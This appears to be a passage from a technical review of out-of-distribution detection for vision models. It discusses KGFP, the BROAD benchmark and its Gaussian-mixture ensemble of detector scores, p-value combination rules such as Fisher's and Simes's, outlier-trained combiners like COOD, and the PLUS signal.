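A separate foundation model, trained on a very large and varied set of images, may have learned to recognize objects that the object detector has not. Whether it can help find objects that the detector left unboxed depends on what triggers the check. *SAM3-O2D2* prompts SAM 3 only with the classes that the object detector has predicted, so it can correct the label of an elephant marked "cow" but does not look for an elephant that has no box.

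In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) check the whole picture instead. Their system, KGFP, takes internal features from the object detector YOLOv8 and a summary of the same picture from DINO, a foundation model trained without labels. It converts both into vectors of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. They trained the conversion on pictures of people from COCO so that the angle is small when YOLOv8 has found every person and large when it has missed at least one.

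With the alarm threshold set at a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the pictures that KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% across all the COCO test pictures. KGFP only rejects pictures where YOLOv8 has probably missed someone, so the car or its driver then has to respond without knowing where that person is.

Ordinary OOD scores barely beat chance at recognising pictures with a missed person. GRAM, ViM and nearest neighbours had AUROCs of 52% to 54%, compared with 92.9% for KGFP. A half-hidden pedestrian in a normal street scene is easy to miss but not unfamiliar. KGFP also had the advantage of training on labelled misses, but a simpler classifier trained on DINO's features with the same labels raised recall only to 69.1%.

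KGFP did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, average recall in accepted pictures was 34.2%, up from 29.1% without a check. The paper's conclusion puts recall at about 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of picture, which its results contradict. ViM did better than KGFP on sketches, at 34.1% against 29.5%, and nearest neighbours did slightly better than KGFP on handmade objects.

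Zimmermann and colleagues expect the two vectors to diverge when either network is given something new, because random vectors in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles. On tattoos, recall in accepted pictures was only 11.9%, which suggests that the vectors often don't diverge. DINO also summarises the whole picture in one vector, so a small object may hardly affect it.

The larger gap is that KGFP learned to predict only missed people, perhaps including the person in a costume. Under its training labels, a picture is safe if YOLOv8 has found every person, even if there is a ladder in the lane. Training KGFP to warn about ladders would require labelled pictures of ladders that YOLOv8 misses, and engineers cannot collect such pictures for objects they have not thought of.

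## Five kinds of unexpected image and an ensemble of scores

KGFP could warn about missed people because it had trained on missed people. Many OOD detectors have a similar but less obvious bias, since researchers design and tune them mainly on images of new classes. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested such detectors on other kinds of unexpected image. Their benchmark, BROAD, has twelve datasets in five groups. They also built a combined detector from existing scores. Kaur and colleagues had merged four scores two years earlier, but mostly to find new classes. The BROAD paper, which later appeared at NeurIPS, made the first full case for combining scores and compared its combined detector with 17 single scores.

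### Twelve datasets in five groups

The familiar images come from ImageNet-1K, and the detectors run on a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50. These are the five groups:

- new classes: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O
- adversarial changes: images altered by two methods of attack, PGD and AutoAttack
- synthetic images: pictures of the known classes from BigGAN, an older image generator, and from Stable Diffusion
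- corruptions: blur, noise, snow and increased brightness, all at the highest of five levels
- several objects: photographs that contain at least two known classes

The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range. That was enough for PGD to cut the ViT's accuracy from 85.3% to below 1%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran each attack once against each network, then tested both networks on all the altered images.

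The last group is the most unusual, because the classifier knows every object in the picture. A photograph of a dog next to a cat has no single correct label, so a classifier that must choose one will give a wrong or at least incomplete answer. A system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat "hat" and let it through. Whether such a picture counts as OOD is a matter of convention. *YolOOD* (2022), which deals with classifiers that can give an image several labels, calls an image OOD only if none of its objects is known.

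To build this group, called CoComageNet, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found 17 classes with the same name in ImageNet and COCO, such as banana, laptop and umbrella. They took COCO photographs with at least two of these classes and kept the 2,000 in which the second-largest class filled the biggest share of the picture. One match is wrong because ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey and COCO's is a toy, so some of the pictures contain an unknown object after all.

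COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet ones in angle, distance and lighting. The control for these differences was a set of 2,000 other COCO photographs that each showed only one of the 17 classes, not counting people. The single scores had AUROCs between 47% and 61% on this set, close to chance. Maximum softmax probability on the ViT scored 53.2% on the control and 71.9% on CoComageNet, so on CoComageNet it mostly detects the second object.

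### Detectors that rank images backwards

The table shows AUROC on the ViT for six of the 17 single scores. DICE computes the energy after removing the less important weights from the last layer. The Mahalanobis score appears twice, once for the last layer and once averaged over all layers.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
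| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 83.8% | 71.3% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% | 68.5% |
| DICE | 55.7% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 86.7% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% |

ViM detects new classes very well but does little better than guessing on adversarial changes. DICE has nearly the opposite pattern. The all-layer Mahalanobis score is the best of the 17 scores on corruptions and the worst on images with several objects.

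An AUROC of 26.1% differs from guessing because the score carries a good deal of information but ranks the images in reverse. In about three comparisons out of four, the ordinary photograph gets the higher unfamiliarity score. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 73.9%, better than any single score in the group. But it would also lower the AUROC on corruptions from 95.6% to 4.4%, and an engineer cannot know in advance which sign will work for the next image.

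The second object seems to cause most of the reversal, because the same score reached 46.7% on the single-class control. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a picture of several things produces a blend of features nearer the centre of the training data than the features of a picture dominated by one thing.

Averages over a group can hide further reversals. These are ResNet-50 results for pairs of datasets from the same group. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient that would push the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes.

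| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | GradNorm | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes: iNaturalist | 88.3% | 90.6% | 93.9% | 61.4% |
| New classes: ImageNet-O | 28.6% | 41.8% | 47.9% | 83.7% |
| Synthetic: BigGAN | 41.4% | 42.4% | 75.7% | 40.7% |
| Synthetic: Stable Diffusion | 69.8% | 73.1% | 55.5% | 81.1% |
| Adversarial: PGD on this network | 30.8% | 18.5% | 15.6% | 86.0% |
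| Adversarial: AutoAttack on this network | 82.2% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 81.1% |

Energy detects AutoAttack images well but is strongly reversed on PGD images, so its 59.6% average over the adversarial group makes it look uniformly weak. PGD takes 40 steps to push the network away from the correct answer, and it can leave the network more certain of a wrong class than it usually is of a right one. A score that treats large logits as a sign of familiarity then ranks the altered image as especially familiar.

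Something similar probably happens with BigGAN. The ResNet classified 88.6% of the BigGAN pictures correctly but only 74.2% of real photographs, so it is likely to be more confident about the fakes. The softmax figure on ImageNet-O is low because the dataset was deliberately built from pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently put in a known class. With the ViT, softmax reached 82.3% on the same pictures.

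### A density model of detector scores

The combined detector uses the scores themselves as a short description of each image. It runs $d$ detectors on image $x$ and collects the results in a vector $s(x)=(s_1(x),\dots,s_d(x))$, where $d$ is five or eight. It then models how these vectors are distributed for familiar images, using a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of $n$ bell-shaped clouds:

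$$p(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_i,\Sigma_i),\qquad u(x)=-\log p(s(x))$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu_i$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ that describes its shape, and a weight $\pi_i$. Expectation-maximisation fits the clouds by alternating between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each cloud and adjusting the clouds to fit the images assigned to them. The detector flags a new image with a high $u(x)$ because its set of scores is improbable.

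Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted ten clouds to the images that the network had classified correctly in a held-out ImageNet set of 45,000. They excluded misclassified images because these tend to have odd scores even though they are familiar. Fitting the model requires no unfamiliar images. It also avoids the hardest part of the density approach because the model describes at most eight numbers per image, compared with 3,072 for the density models that gave house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs.

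An invented example with two scores shows what a joint model adds. Rescale both so that familiar images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the scores usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of $\rho=0.9$. Image A has scores of 1.5 and 1.5, and image B has scores of 1.5 and −1.5. Taken one at a time, all four values are ordinary, because about 13% of familiar images lie at least that far from the average. For a single cloud, the density depends on the squared distance

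$$D^2=\frac{s_1^2-2\rho s_1s_2+s_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

This comes to 2.4 for A and 45 for B. A threshold of about 6 passes 95% of familiar images, so A passes and B is far above it. B's density is nearly two billion times lower than A's. B's scores are unusual only because they disagree with each other, which almost never happens on familiar images.

A plain average would make B look perfectly ordinary, because 1.5 and −1.5 cancel. *SABRE* (2026) reports that confidence-based detectors ranked ordinary tissue images as more anomalous than real outliers. Averaging several detectors with equal weight gave results near chance, because these reversed detectors cancelled the sound ones.

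The density model can also use a reversed score, since it flags both unusually high and unusually low values. The best evidence comes from PGD images on the ResNet, where six of the eight scores in the ensemble designed for that network had an AUROC below 50%. The ensemble still reached 89.2%, slightly above the 88.2% of the best single score.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had used the same principle with statistics from generative models. They wanted to correct density models that assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. One version of their method multiplies a separate density for each statistic, which assumes that the statistics are independent. In the two-score example, it would give A and B the same value and pass both. The other version models the statistics jointly.

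### Larger gains on the transformer than on the ResNet

There are three ensembles. One combines eight scores chosen for the ViT, another combines eight chosen for the ResNet, and a fast one combines five that need little extra computation. The table compares the ensemble designed for each network with the best single score in each group. The best score differs from group to group, so achieving the "best single" results in practice would require always knowing in advance what kind of image is coming.

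| Group | ViT: best single | ViT: ensemble | ResNet: best single | ResNet: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 97.4% | 95.0% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial | 85.6% | 82.7% | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| Synthetic | 77.8% | 78.5% | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Corruptions | 95.6% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Several objects | 72.5% | 73.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Average | 85.8% | 84.4% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

A real engineer has to choose one score and keep it. On the ViT, the best choice is the last-layer Mahalanobis score, which averages 77.6%. The ensemble averages 84.4%, almost seven points better and close to what the ideal engineer would achieve. It rarely beats the best single score for a group, but it never fails as badly as the 26.1% result.

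On the ResNet, the best fixed choice is SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. It averages 71.9%, and the ensemble beats it by only two points. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of 4.04 points, but they measure it against ReAct, the third-best single score. There was also less to gain on this network, because even the ideal engineer would beat SHE by only 3.6 points.

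With the ResNet, plain softmax scores 67.5% on images with several objects, and all three ensembles score lower, between 54% and 61%. The ensemble designed for the ViT has two published figures for this case, 53.8% and 61.3%, and using the higher one would raise its ResNet average from 71.9% to 73.4%. With the ViT, all three ensembles score higher than softmax on these images, but by less than three points.

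Dilution may explain part of the loss. Suppose eight scores are independent and normally distributed, and an image is unusual on only one of them. Used alone, that score would have to lie about 2 standard deviations from its average to trigger an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. In a joint model of all eight, it would have to lie about 2.9 away, because the threshold must also allow for ordinary variation in the other seven. On several-object images, both Mahalanobis scores on the ResNet had AUROCs below 40%, and ViM was at chance. If these three scores are only mildly unusual on such images, they add little evidence and make the softmax signal harder to detect.

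The averages also weight the five groups equally, so one dataset of photographs with several objects counts as much as four corruptions combined. For a system that needs to detect only new classes, the last-layer Mahalanobis score on the ViT is better than the ensemble and takes far less computation.

The ensemble's main drawback is the time it takes. Classifying an image and computing the ensemble's scores takes 11.5 times as long as classification alone on the ViT, and 10.9 times as long on the ResNet. Most of the extra time comes from a few scores. CADet, which compares the network's responses to altered copies of the image, takes about five times as long as classification alone, and ODIN about three times. The fast ensemble leaves out these slow scores. It takes 25% longer than classification alone on the ViT and 19% longer on the ResNet, and still averages 82.7% and 72.3%. It therefore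 keeps most of the gain on the ViT. On the ResNet, it is better than SHE by only a third of a point, and SHE adds almost no time.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate images the network misclassifies from those it classifies correctly. Averaged over ordinary, adversarial and corrupted images, the fast ensemble was best on both networks, with 91.0% on the ViT and 86.1% on the ResNet, where it led by half a point. For mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, softmax was better, with 86.3% on the ResNet compared with the fast ensemble's 79.2%. Using the fast ensemble instead of softmax would therefore make a system that mostly processes familiar images somewhat worse at detecting its errors.

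### Choosing scores without seeing the test

An ensemble can look good because its designers chose its members after seeing which ones would help. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tried to avoid this by using only familiar images to choose the scores. They measured the correlations between scores on ordinary validation images and avoided combining strongly correlated ones. Between similar scores, they preferred the one that better predicted the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. They discarded two scores that predicted these mistakes no better than chance: the length of the logit vector and the Mahalanobis distance in the first block of layers.

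This rule leaves room for judgement. On the ResNet, the first-block distance predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 51.3% and was discarded. The all-layer distance, at 54.7%, and the last-layer distance, at 55.5%, were kept. No cutoff between 51% and 55% was stated. The all-layer distance was then the best single score on adversarial changes for both networks, and on corruptions for the ViT. A slightly stricter cutoff would have removed it, and probably much of the ensemble's strength in those groups. Nothing indicates that test results influenced the choice, but the published rule is too loose to exclude that possibility.

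The same case shows that how well a score predicts mistakes is a poor guide to its value in an ensemble. On the ViT, the all-layer distance predicted mistakes on ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 54.9%, compared with 89.2% for softmax. But it detected blur and noise almost perfectly, while softmax scored 88.8% and 85.7%. Choosing scores only by how well they predict mistakes would favour scores like softmax and make the ensemble less varied.

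The detectors also reflect some prior knowledge of unfamiliar images. ODIN's default settings come from earlier tuning on new classes, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge, and many of the other scores became well known because they did well on new-class benchmarks. This could have inflated the results on new classes, but it can hardly explain the results on images with several objects, which nobody had used as a test before.

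The number of clouds is a safer choice, since they picked it by the same rule and it matters little on the ViT, where one cloud gave an average of 82.9% and ten gave 83.7%. On the ResNet, one cloud gave 71.9% and twenty gave 71.4%, no better than SHE, so the small gain there depends on choosing the number well. The ten-cloud figures are also lower than the headline results, by 0.8 points on the ViT and 0.4 on the ResNet, for what appear to be the same settings. The study reports no error bars. A discrepancy of that size is unimportant for a gain of seven points but matters more for a gain of two.

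### Later tests of the case for combination

Later work supports BROAD's main finding that a detector's rank depends on the network and the data. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) compared 16 existing methods on two ImageNet networks and four sets of new classes, and at least nine of them ranked in the top three in some test. A combined score, the product of several detectors' outputs, ranked in the top three in every test. On one network it missed 27.6% of unfamiliar images on average, six percentage points fewer than the best single method.

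Some evidence weakens the case for combining detectors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared several detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they ranked the types of unfamiliar image similarly. Adversarial and flipped photographs scored as nearly familiar, and butterflies and handwritten digits as more novel. AUROC stayed high throughout. If the same types are hard for every detector, adding a second one helps little. *TASTE* (2026) found large differences in detection among datasets, corruptions and attacks, but such differences support combining detectors only if they vary from one detector to another, as they do in BROAD.

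In the newest test, which focuses on adversarial changes, Gursoy and Mansard (*TriScore*, 2026) ran 15 single detectors against ten attacks on four ImageNet networks. Each detector averaged below 60% on at least one network. Their own detector combines an energy score with measures of how close the image is to a decision boundary and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. It averaged between 62.1% and 72.0% on the four networks, the best result on each, though it led by only half a point on one.

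The ensemble's advantage did not extend to new classes, where seven of the single detectors had a higher average. So a combination can also specialize in one kind of shift if its designers choose the members with that shift in mind. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes the related argument that any fixed weighting will be suboptimal for at least one type of shift.

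Gursoy and Mansard also tested whether their own scores were necessary. Three existing detectors (GEN, nearest neighbours and softmax) combined averaged 66.8% over the four networks, one point more than *TriScore*. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining unlike signals, whichever they are. But adding a signal can also reduce performance. An equal-weight average of energy and the boundary measure scored 64.0% on the attacks, and including the flip-and-crop measure lowered it to 61.9%. The three together reached 65.8% only when the weights varied from image to image.

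In both studies, the attackers tried to fool only the classifier. When Gursoy and Mansard let the attacker target the detector too, the combined score failed. Guille-Escuret and colleagues warn that adversarial detectors generally have this weakness, so their ensemble's 82.7% on adversarial changes applies to attackers who do not know about the ensemble.

BROAD's corruptions have also become less useful as a test. BROAD took its blur, noise, snow and brightness corruptions from an existing collection. According to *LAION-C* (2025), most corruptions in that collection are now familiar to models trained on web images, which include many blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* offers six new kinds of distortion. Nobody appears to have run BROAD's ensemble on them, so its 92.8% on corruptions may not carry over to newer networks or less familiar distortions.

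## Ways of combining detectors without knowing what will appear

BROAD's ensemble uses a density model to merge its detectors' scores. Other rules include raising an alarm whenever any detector does, counting votes, averaging the scores, or training another model to merge them. Engineers usually choose a rule before anyone knows what unfamiliar objects will appear. False alarms are easier to control because engineers can measure them using only familiar images.

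### What a second alarm costs

If two detectors each flag 5% of familiar images, and an image counts as flagged when either detector flags it, the pair will flag between 5% and 10% of familiar images. The total is 5% if they always flag the same images and 10% if they never do. If their false alarms are independent, it is $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. To bring the total back to 5%, each detector may flag only about 2.5%, and the stricter thresholds let more unfamiliar objects pass.

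Requiring both detectors to flag an image has the opposite effect. Two independent detectors set at 5% would both flag only 0.25% of familiar images, so each threshold can be loosened to flag 22% while the pair together still flags about 5%. A majority vote among three or more detectors lies between these extremes. Averaging applies a single threshold to the mean of the detectors' scores, after the engineer standardises each score by subtracting its average on familiar images and dividing by its standard deviation.

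Each of these rules works better on some objects than on others. In an invented example, three detectors give independent scores that follow a bell curve on familiar images, and every rule has a total false-alarm rate of 5%. One unfamiliar object raises a single score by two standard deviations, and another raises all three scores by the same amount.

| Rule | Familiar images each detector may flag | Caught if one score responds | Caught if all three respond |
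|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, which responds | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Any of the three | 1.7% | 47% | 84% |
| At least two | 13.5% | 21% | 91% |
| All three | 37% | 13% | 86% |
| Average of standardised scores | – | 31% | 97% |

When only one detector responds to an object, no rule does as well as that detector alone, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Picking one of the three at random would catch the object 25% of the time. The "any" rule and the average do better than this, while the other two rules do worse. When all three respond, the average is best because it combines their moderate evidence. Blind spots resemble the first case, which favours the "any" rule. Real detectors also tend to miss the same objects, which reduces the gains in the last column.

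The thresholds in the table are based on the assumption that the detectors are independent. Engineers can avoid this assumption by tightening all the thresholds together until the combined rule flags 5% of a held-out set of familiar images.

### Turning scores into p-values

Standardising gives scores the same average and spread but not the same shape. A score with a long tail still produces more extreme values than the others, so it would trigger most of the alarms under an "any" rule. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) instead convert each score into a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images that score at least as unfamiliar as the new image. If 30 out of 1,000 familiar images do, the p-value is 3%. Scores from different detectors then count equally when they are equally rare among familiar images, whatever their units.

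The more detectors an engineer runs, the likelier it is that one p-value falls below 5% by chance. Statisticians have several corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors, $k$, and keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the detectors are correlated. It is wasteful if they nearly duplicate one another. Simes's rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of $\frac{k}{i}p_{(i)}$, where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. With two detectors, it flags an image if one p-value is below 2.5% or both are below 5%. Its guarantee covers independent detectors and many kinds of positive correlation. Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all the detectors:

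$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

If the detectors are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom on familiar images, which gives the threshold.

Suppose image A has p-values of 4% and 4%, and image B has 2% and 90%. Bonferroni flags B, with a corrected p-value of 4%, but passes A, at 8%. Fisher's method does the reverse, with combined p-values of 1.2% for A and 9.0% for B. Simes's rule flags both. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for large numbers of tests, flags the same images as Simes's rule.

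*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that applies a Benjamini–Hochberg-type procedure to conformal p-values. These p-values carry a probabilistic guarantee that limits false alarms as long as new familiar images resemble the held-out ones, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar objects go undetected.

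Correlation matters for Fisher's threshold. In the extreme case where two detectors are copies, every piece of evidence counts twice, and a threshold meant for 5% false alarms would give 9.3%. Dadalto and colleagues use a correction by the statistician Morton Brown, which replaces the usual distribution with a chi-squared distribution multiplied by $c$ and with $k'$ degrees of freedom:

$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{2\,\mathbb E[F]},\qquad k'=\frac{2\,\mathbb E[F]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

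For two independent detectors, $c=1$ and $k'=4$, so the method reduces to Fisher's original. Two copies of the same detector give $c=2$ and $k'=2$, which amounts to counting one detector twice. The correction changes the threshold but not the ranking of images, so the AUROC stays the same.

Dadalto and colleagues tested these rules with 14 detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They used eight unfamiliar sets, including NINCO and versions of older sets from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed known objects. The table gives AUROC.

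| Rule or detector | Average of eight sets | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 89.8% | 75.8% | 84.3% | 96.4% |
| Average p-value | 89.3% | 75.2% | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| Simes's rule | 89.2% | 75.0% | 83.0% | 97.0% |
| Smallest p-value ("any") | 88.5% | 74.8% | 80.9% | 97.2% |
| Largest p-value ("all") | 86.5% | 68.7% | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Cosine score, the best single detector | 88.4% | 69.6% | 82.7% | 98.4% |
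| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.5% | 78.2% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

On average, Fisher's method was only 1.4 points better than the best individual detector, and it beat all the individual detectors on four of the eight sets. Its advantage is consistency, since it was never more than 2.7 points behind the best detector on any set. The cosine score was 8.6 points behind on SSB-Hard, and relative Mahalanobis was 15.7 points behind on Textures.

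The p-values contributed little to this. A plain average of standardised scores reached 89.3%, half a point less than Fisher's method, so Dadalto and colleagues' claim that simple statistics are inadequate is too strong. P-values helped the "any" rule more, raising it from 87.4% to 88.5%, as expected if long tails caused many of its false alarms.

### Which detectors to include

Dadalto and colleagues also tried every possible subset of their 14 detectors. The best group of four (ReAct, the cosine score, relative Mahalanobis and GradNorm) averaged 91.4%, compared with 89.8% for all 14. GradNorm was the second-worst of the 14 on its own. On SSB-Hard, it scored only 63.3% alone, but the best group of four for that set included it and reached 79.7%, higher than any single detector. A weak detector can therefore be useful if its errors differ from those of the others, and removing the weakest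 detector from a group did not always help.

These groups were picked after the test because they scored best. There are 1,001 ways to choose four detectors out of 14, so the best result is partly luck. The best four for SSB-Hard also had no member in common with the best four for SSB-Easy, whose classes are farther from those of ImageNet-1K. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of object will appear can't use either result to choose. Larger groups had better average and worst-case results, so using every available detector is a reasonable default.

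Novello and colleagues started with 28 scores and merged small groups of them by four rules:

- a majority vote in which ties count as alarms, so that a vote between two detectors is the same as the "any" rule
- the empirical joint distribution, which flags an image if a large enough share of familiar images score no higher than it on every detector
- copulas, which describe the same joint distribution with a smooth formula for each score and another for how the scores depend on one another
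- centre-outward quantiles, which match the familiar images' score vectors to points on nested shells and flag images that lie outside the outer shells

All four methods need only familiar images to set their boundaries. Novello and colleagues also require that raising an unfamiliarity score never cancels an alarm. This is sensible when detectors work as intended, but it rules out using a reversed detector, one that gives unfamiliar images lower scores than familiar ones. The density model in BROAD can use such a detector.

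A less obvious limitation of the joint distribution is that an image must have fairly high scores on all detectors to exceed a large share of familiar images on every score at once. With two independent scores and 5% false alarms, that share must be about 0.70 to trigger an alarm, so an image below the 70th percentile on either score never does. The rule is therefore a softer form of requiring both detectors to flag an image, and a poor choice for objects that only one detects.

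On the benchmarks, though, the choice of scores mattered more than the choice of rule for combining them. The next table shows AUROC on near-OOD images for a network trained on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The best single detector scored 83.8%. Beam search builds larger groups of scores by adding scores to the best smaller groups. The regression method tests 1,000 random groups of at most four scores and estimates which scores most often belong to good groups.

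| How the scores were chosen | Majority vote | Joint distribution | Copulas | Centre-outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair | 83.8% | 85.5% | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| Beam search | 84.5% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Regression | 87.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |

Beam search may have done worse because it discards early any score that helps only alongside several others. The gains also depended on the data. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, no combination beat the best single detector by more than 0.4 points, and some pairs did slightly worse. Using more than four scores generally either didn't improve the AUROC or lowered it.

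Novello and colleagues made these choices using unfamiliar images from the same datasets as the test images. They repeated the search with substitute outliers from other datasets, and many of the resulting groups balanced near-OOD and far-OOD detection better than any single detector. But each search returned between 9 and 18 groups, so an engineer would still have to pick one.

### Training on labelled outliers

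If choosing the scores requires unfamiliar images anyway, an engineer could use those images to learn the whole rule. In *COOD* (2024), Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues did this for photographs of plants and animals. They computed 19 scores for each image and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the scores. A random forest can learn, for instance, that a long distance to the nearest training images matters more when those images belong to many different species.

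One of the new scores compares two guesses at the species, one from the classifier's last layer and the other from the labels of the nearest training images. It counts the steps between the two species in the biological family tree, so a disagreement between two birds of the same genus matters less than one between a bird and a plant.

Each detector's threshold passes 99% of the familiar images that the classifier labels correctly. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images caught.

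| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax probability | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,142 species (iNaturalist 2018) | ImageNet photographs of things other than organisms | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates | The same kind of photographs | 55.3% | 94.6% |
| 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates | Norwegian organisms that are not vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
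| Eight broad categories such as plants and flies | ImageNet photographs of things other than organisms | 19.3% | 85.8% |

Dividing the logits by 2 before taking the maximum softmax probability gave a better single score than the standard version, but COOD clearly beat both. The 1% false-alarm rate counts only familiar images that the classifier gets right. The iNaturalist classifier got about 40% of its test images wrong. With those included, COOD flagged nearly 5% of all familiar images. Maximum softmax probability flagged about the same share, so the comparison is fair.

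Hogeweg and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to see which scores the forest relied on. For the eight broad categories, distances to the nearest training images contributed most, with extra weight where those images belonged to many classes. For the two species classifiers, the softened softmax score contributed most. Some scores that were weak alone contributed a good deal when combined with others.

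SHAP measures how much the forest used a score, so it can't establish Hogeweg and colleagues' conclusion that different scores are essential for different tasks. If two scores carry similar information, the forest may rely on one and still do almost as well without it. Testing this would mean removing scores and retraining, which they left for later work.

A more serious objection is that a detector trained on outliers may acquire new blind spots. COOD trained and tested its detector on outliers from the same sources, so it doesn't show how the detector handles a new kind. If every training outlier lies far from the familiar images, the forest can learn to depend on distance and largely ignore confidence. It would then miss an object with ordinary features and low confidence, which maximum softmax probability alone would have caught. The classifier that Shafaei and colleagues trained on outliers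 for OD-test failed in a similar way when the kind of outlier changed.

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, also used labelled outliers to train a small neural network that merges 15 detectors. They concede that such methods perform worse when the outliers come from a different source than those used for tuning.

Their tests with adversarial attacks show both the benefit and the danger of training with labels. On a ResNet attacked with PGD, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.8%, so it ranked nearly every attacked image as more familiar than the real ones. The trained network reached 99.7%. With labels, a network can learn that very high confidence is suspicious and use the reversed score to detect attacks. But maximum softmax probability usually ranked images from another attack, DeepFool, as less familiar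 than real ones, with an AUROC of 79.8%. A network trained only on PGD images would probably misread confidence on DeepFool images.

A detector trained on outliers can still do poorly on outliers of the same kind. Walkowiak and colleagues compared their network with an older method that learns a weight for the Mahalanobis score at each layer, using outliers from the same dataset it will be tested on. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the older method scored 97.4% on house numbers but only 67.9% on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary Mahalanobis score reached 90.3%.

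### One extra signal for eighteen detectors

A fixed rule that combines only two detectors avoids the search and the training on outliers. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) designed a signal called PLUS for near-OOD images and added it to each of 18 existing detectors.

PLUS starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a mixture of a few directions from a large dictionary. This dictionary has 6,144 directions, of which at most 32 are active for any image. For each class $c$, PLUS picks the 16 directions that are most active in that class's training images and measures new images only along those. If the classifier assigns an image to class $c$, its unfamiliarity is

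$$u_{+}(x)=\lVert\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(Q_c^\top z-\mu_c)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector scaled to length one, the columns of $Q_c$ span the 16 directions, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the average and covariance of the class along them. This is a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class. It is meant to detect cases such as a fur seal, which may activate the features of a sea lion strongly but in unusual proportions. Shin and Kim standardise this signal and the existing score on familiar images, then add half of the first to the second. They use the same weight for every detector, network and dataset.

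PLUS improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on each of seven networks, but the gain was small for strong detectors. On a ViT, relative Mahalanobis rose from 80.0% to 81.5%, while Energy, which started at only 62.4%, gained 10.9 points.

Adding PLUS improved far-OOD detection in 321 of 378 cases, and no detector lost more than about 1.8 points on any dataset. Most of the losses were on Textures, where half of the 18 detectors got worse on the ViT and on Swin-T, another transformer. PLUS alone is weak there, with an AUROC of 74% to 78%, because pictures of pure texture deviate little along a class's own directions. Combining it with a detector that already separates textures well mostly adds noise.

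In the same results, ASH is an extreme example of a detector whose performance depends on the network. It removes an image's weaker activations and rescales the rest. Its far-OOD AUROC was 95.74% on a ResNet-50, the highest of the 18 detectors, but 44.64% on Swin-T, which is worse than guessing. PLUS raised ASH's AUROC on Swin-T to 74.6%, but the entropy-based score GEN reached 91.0% there alone, so replacing a failed detector would help far more than combining it with another.

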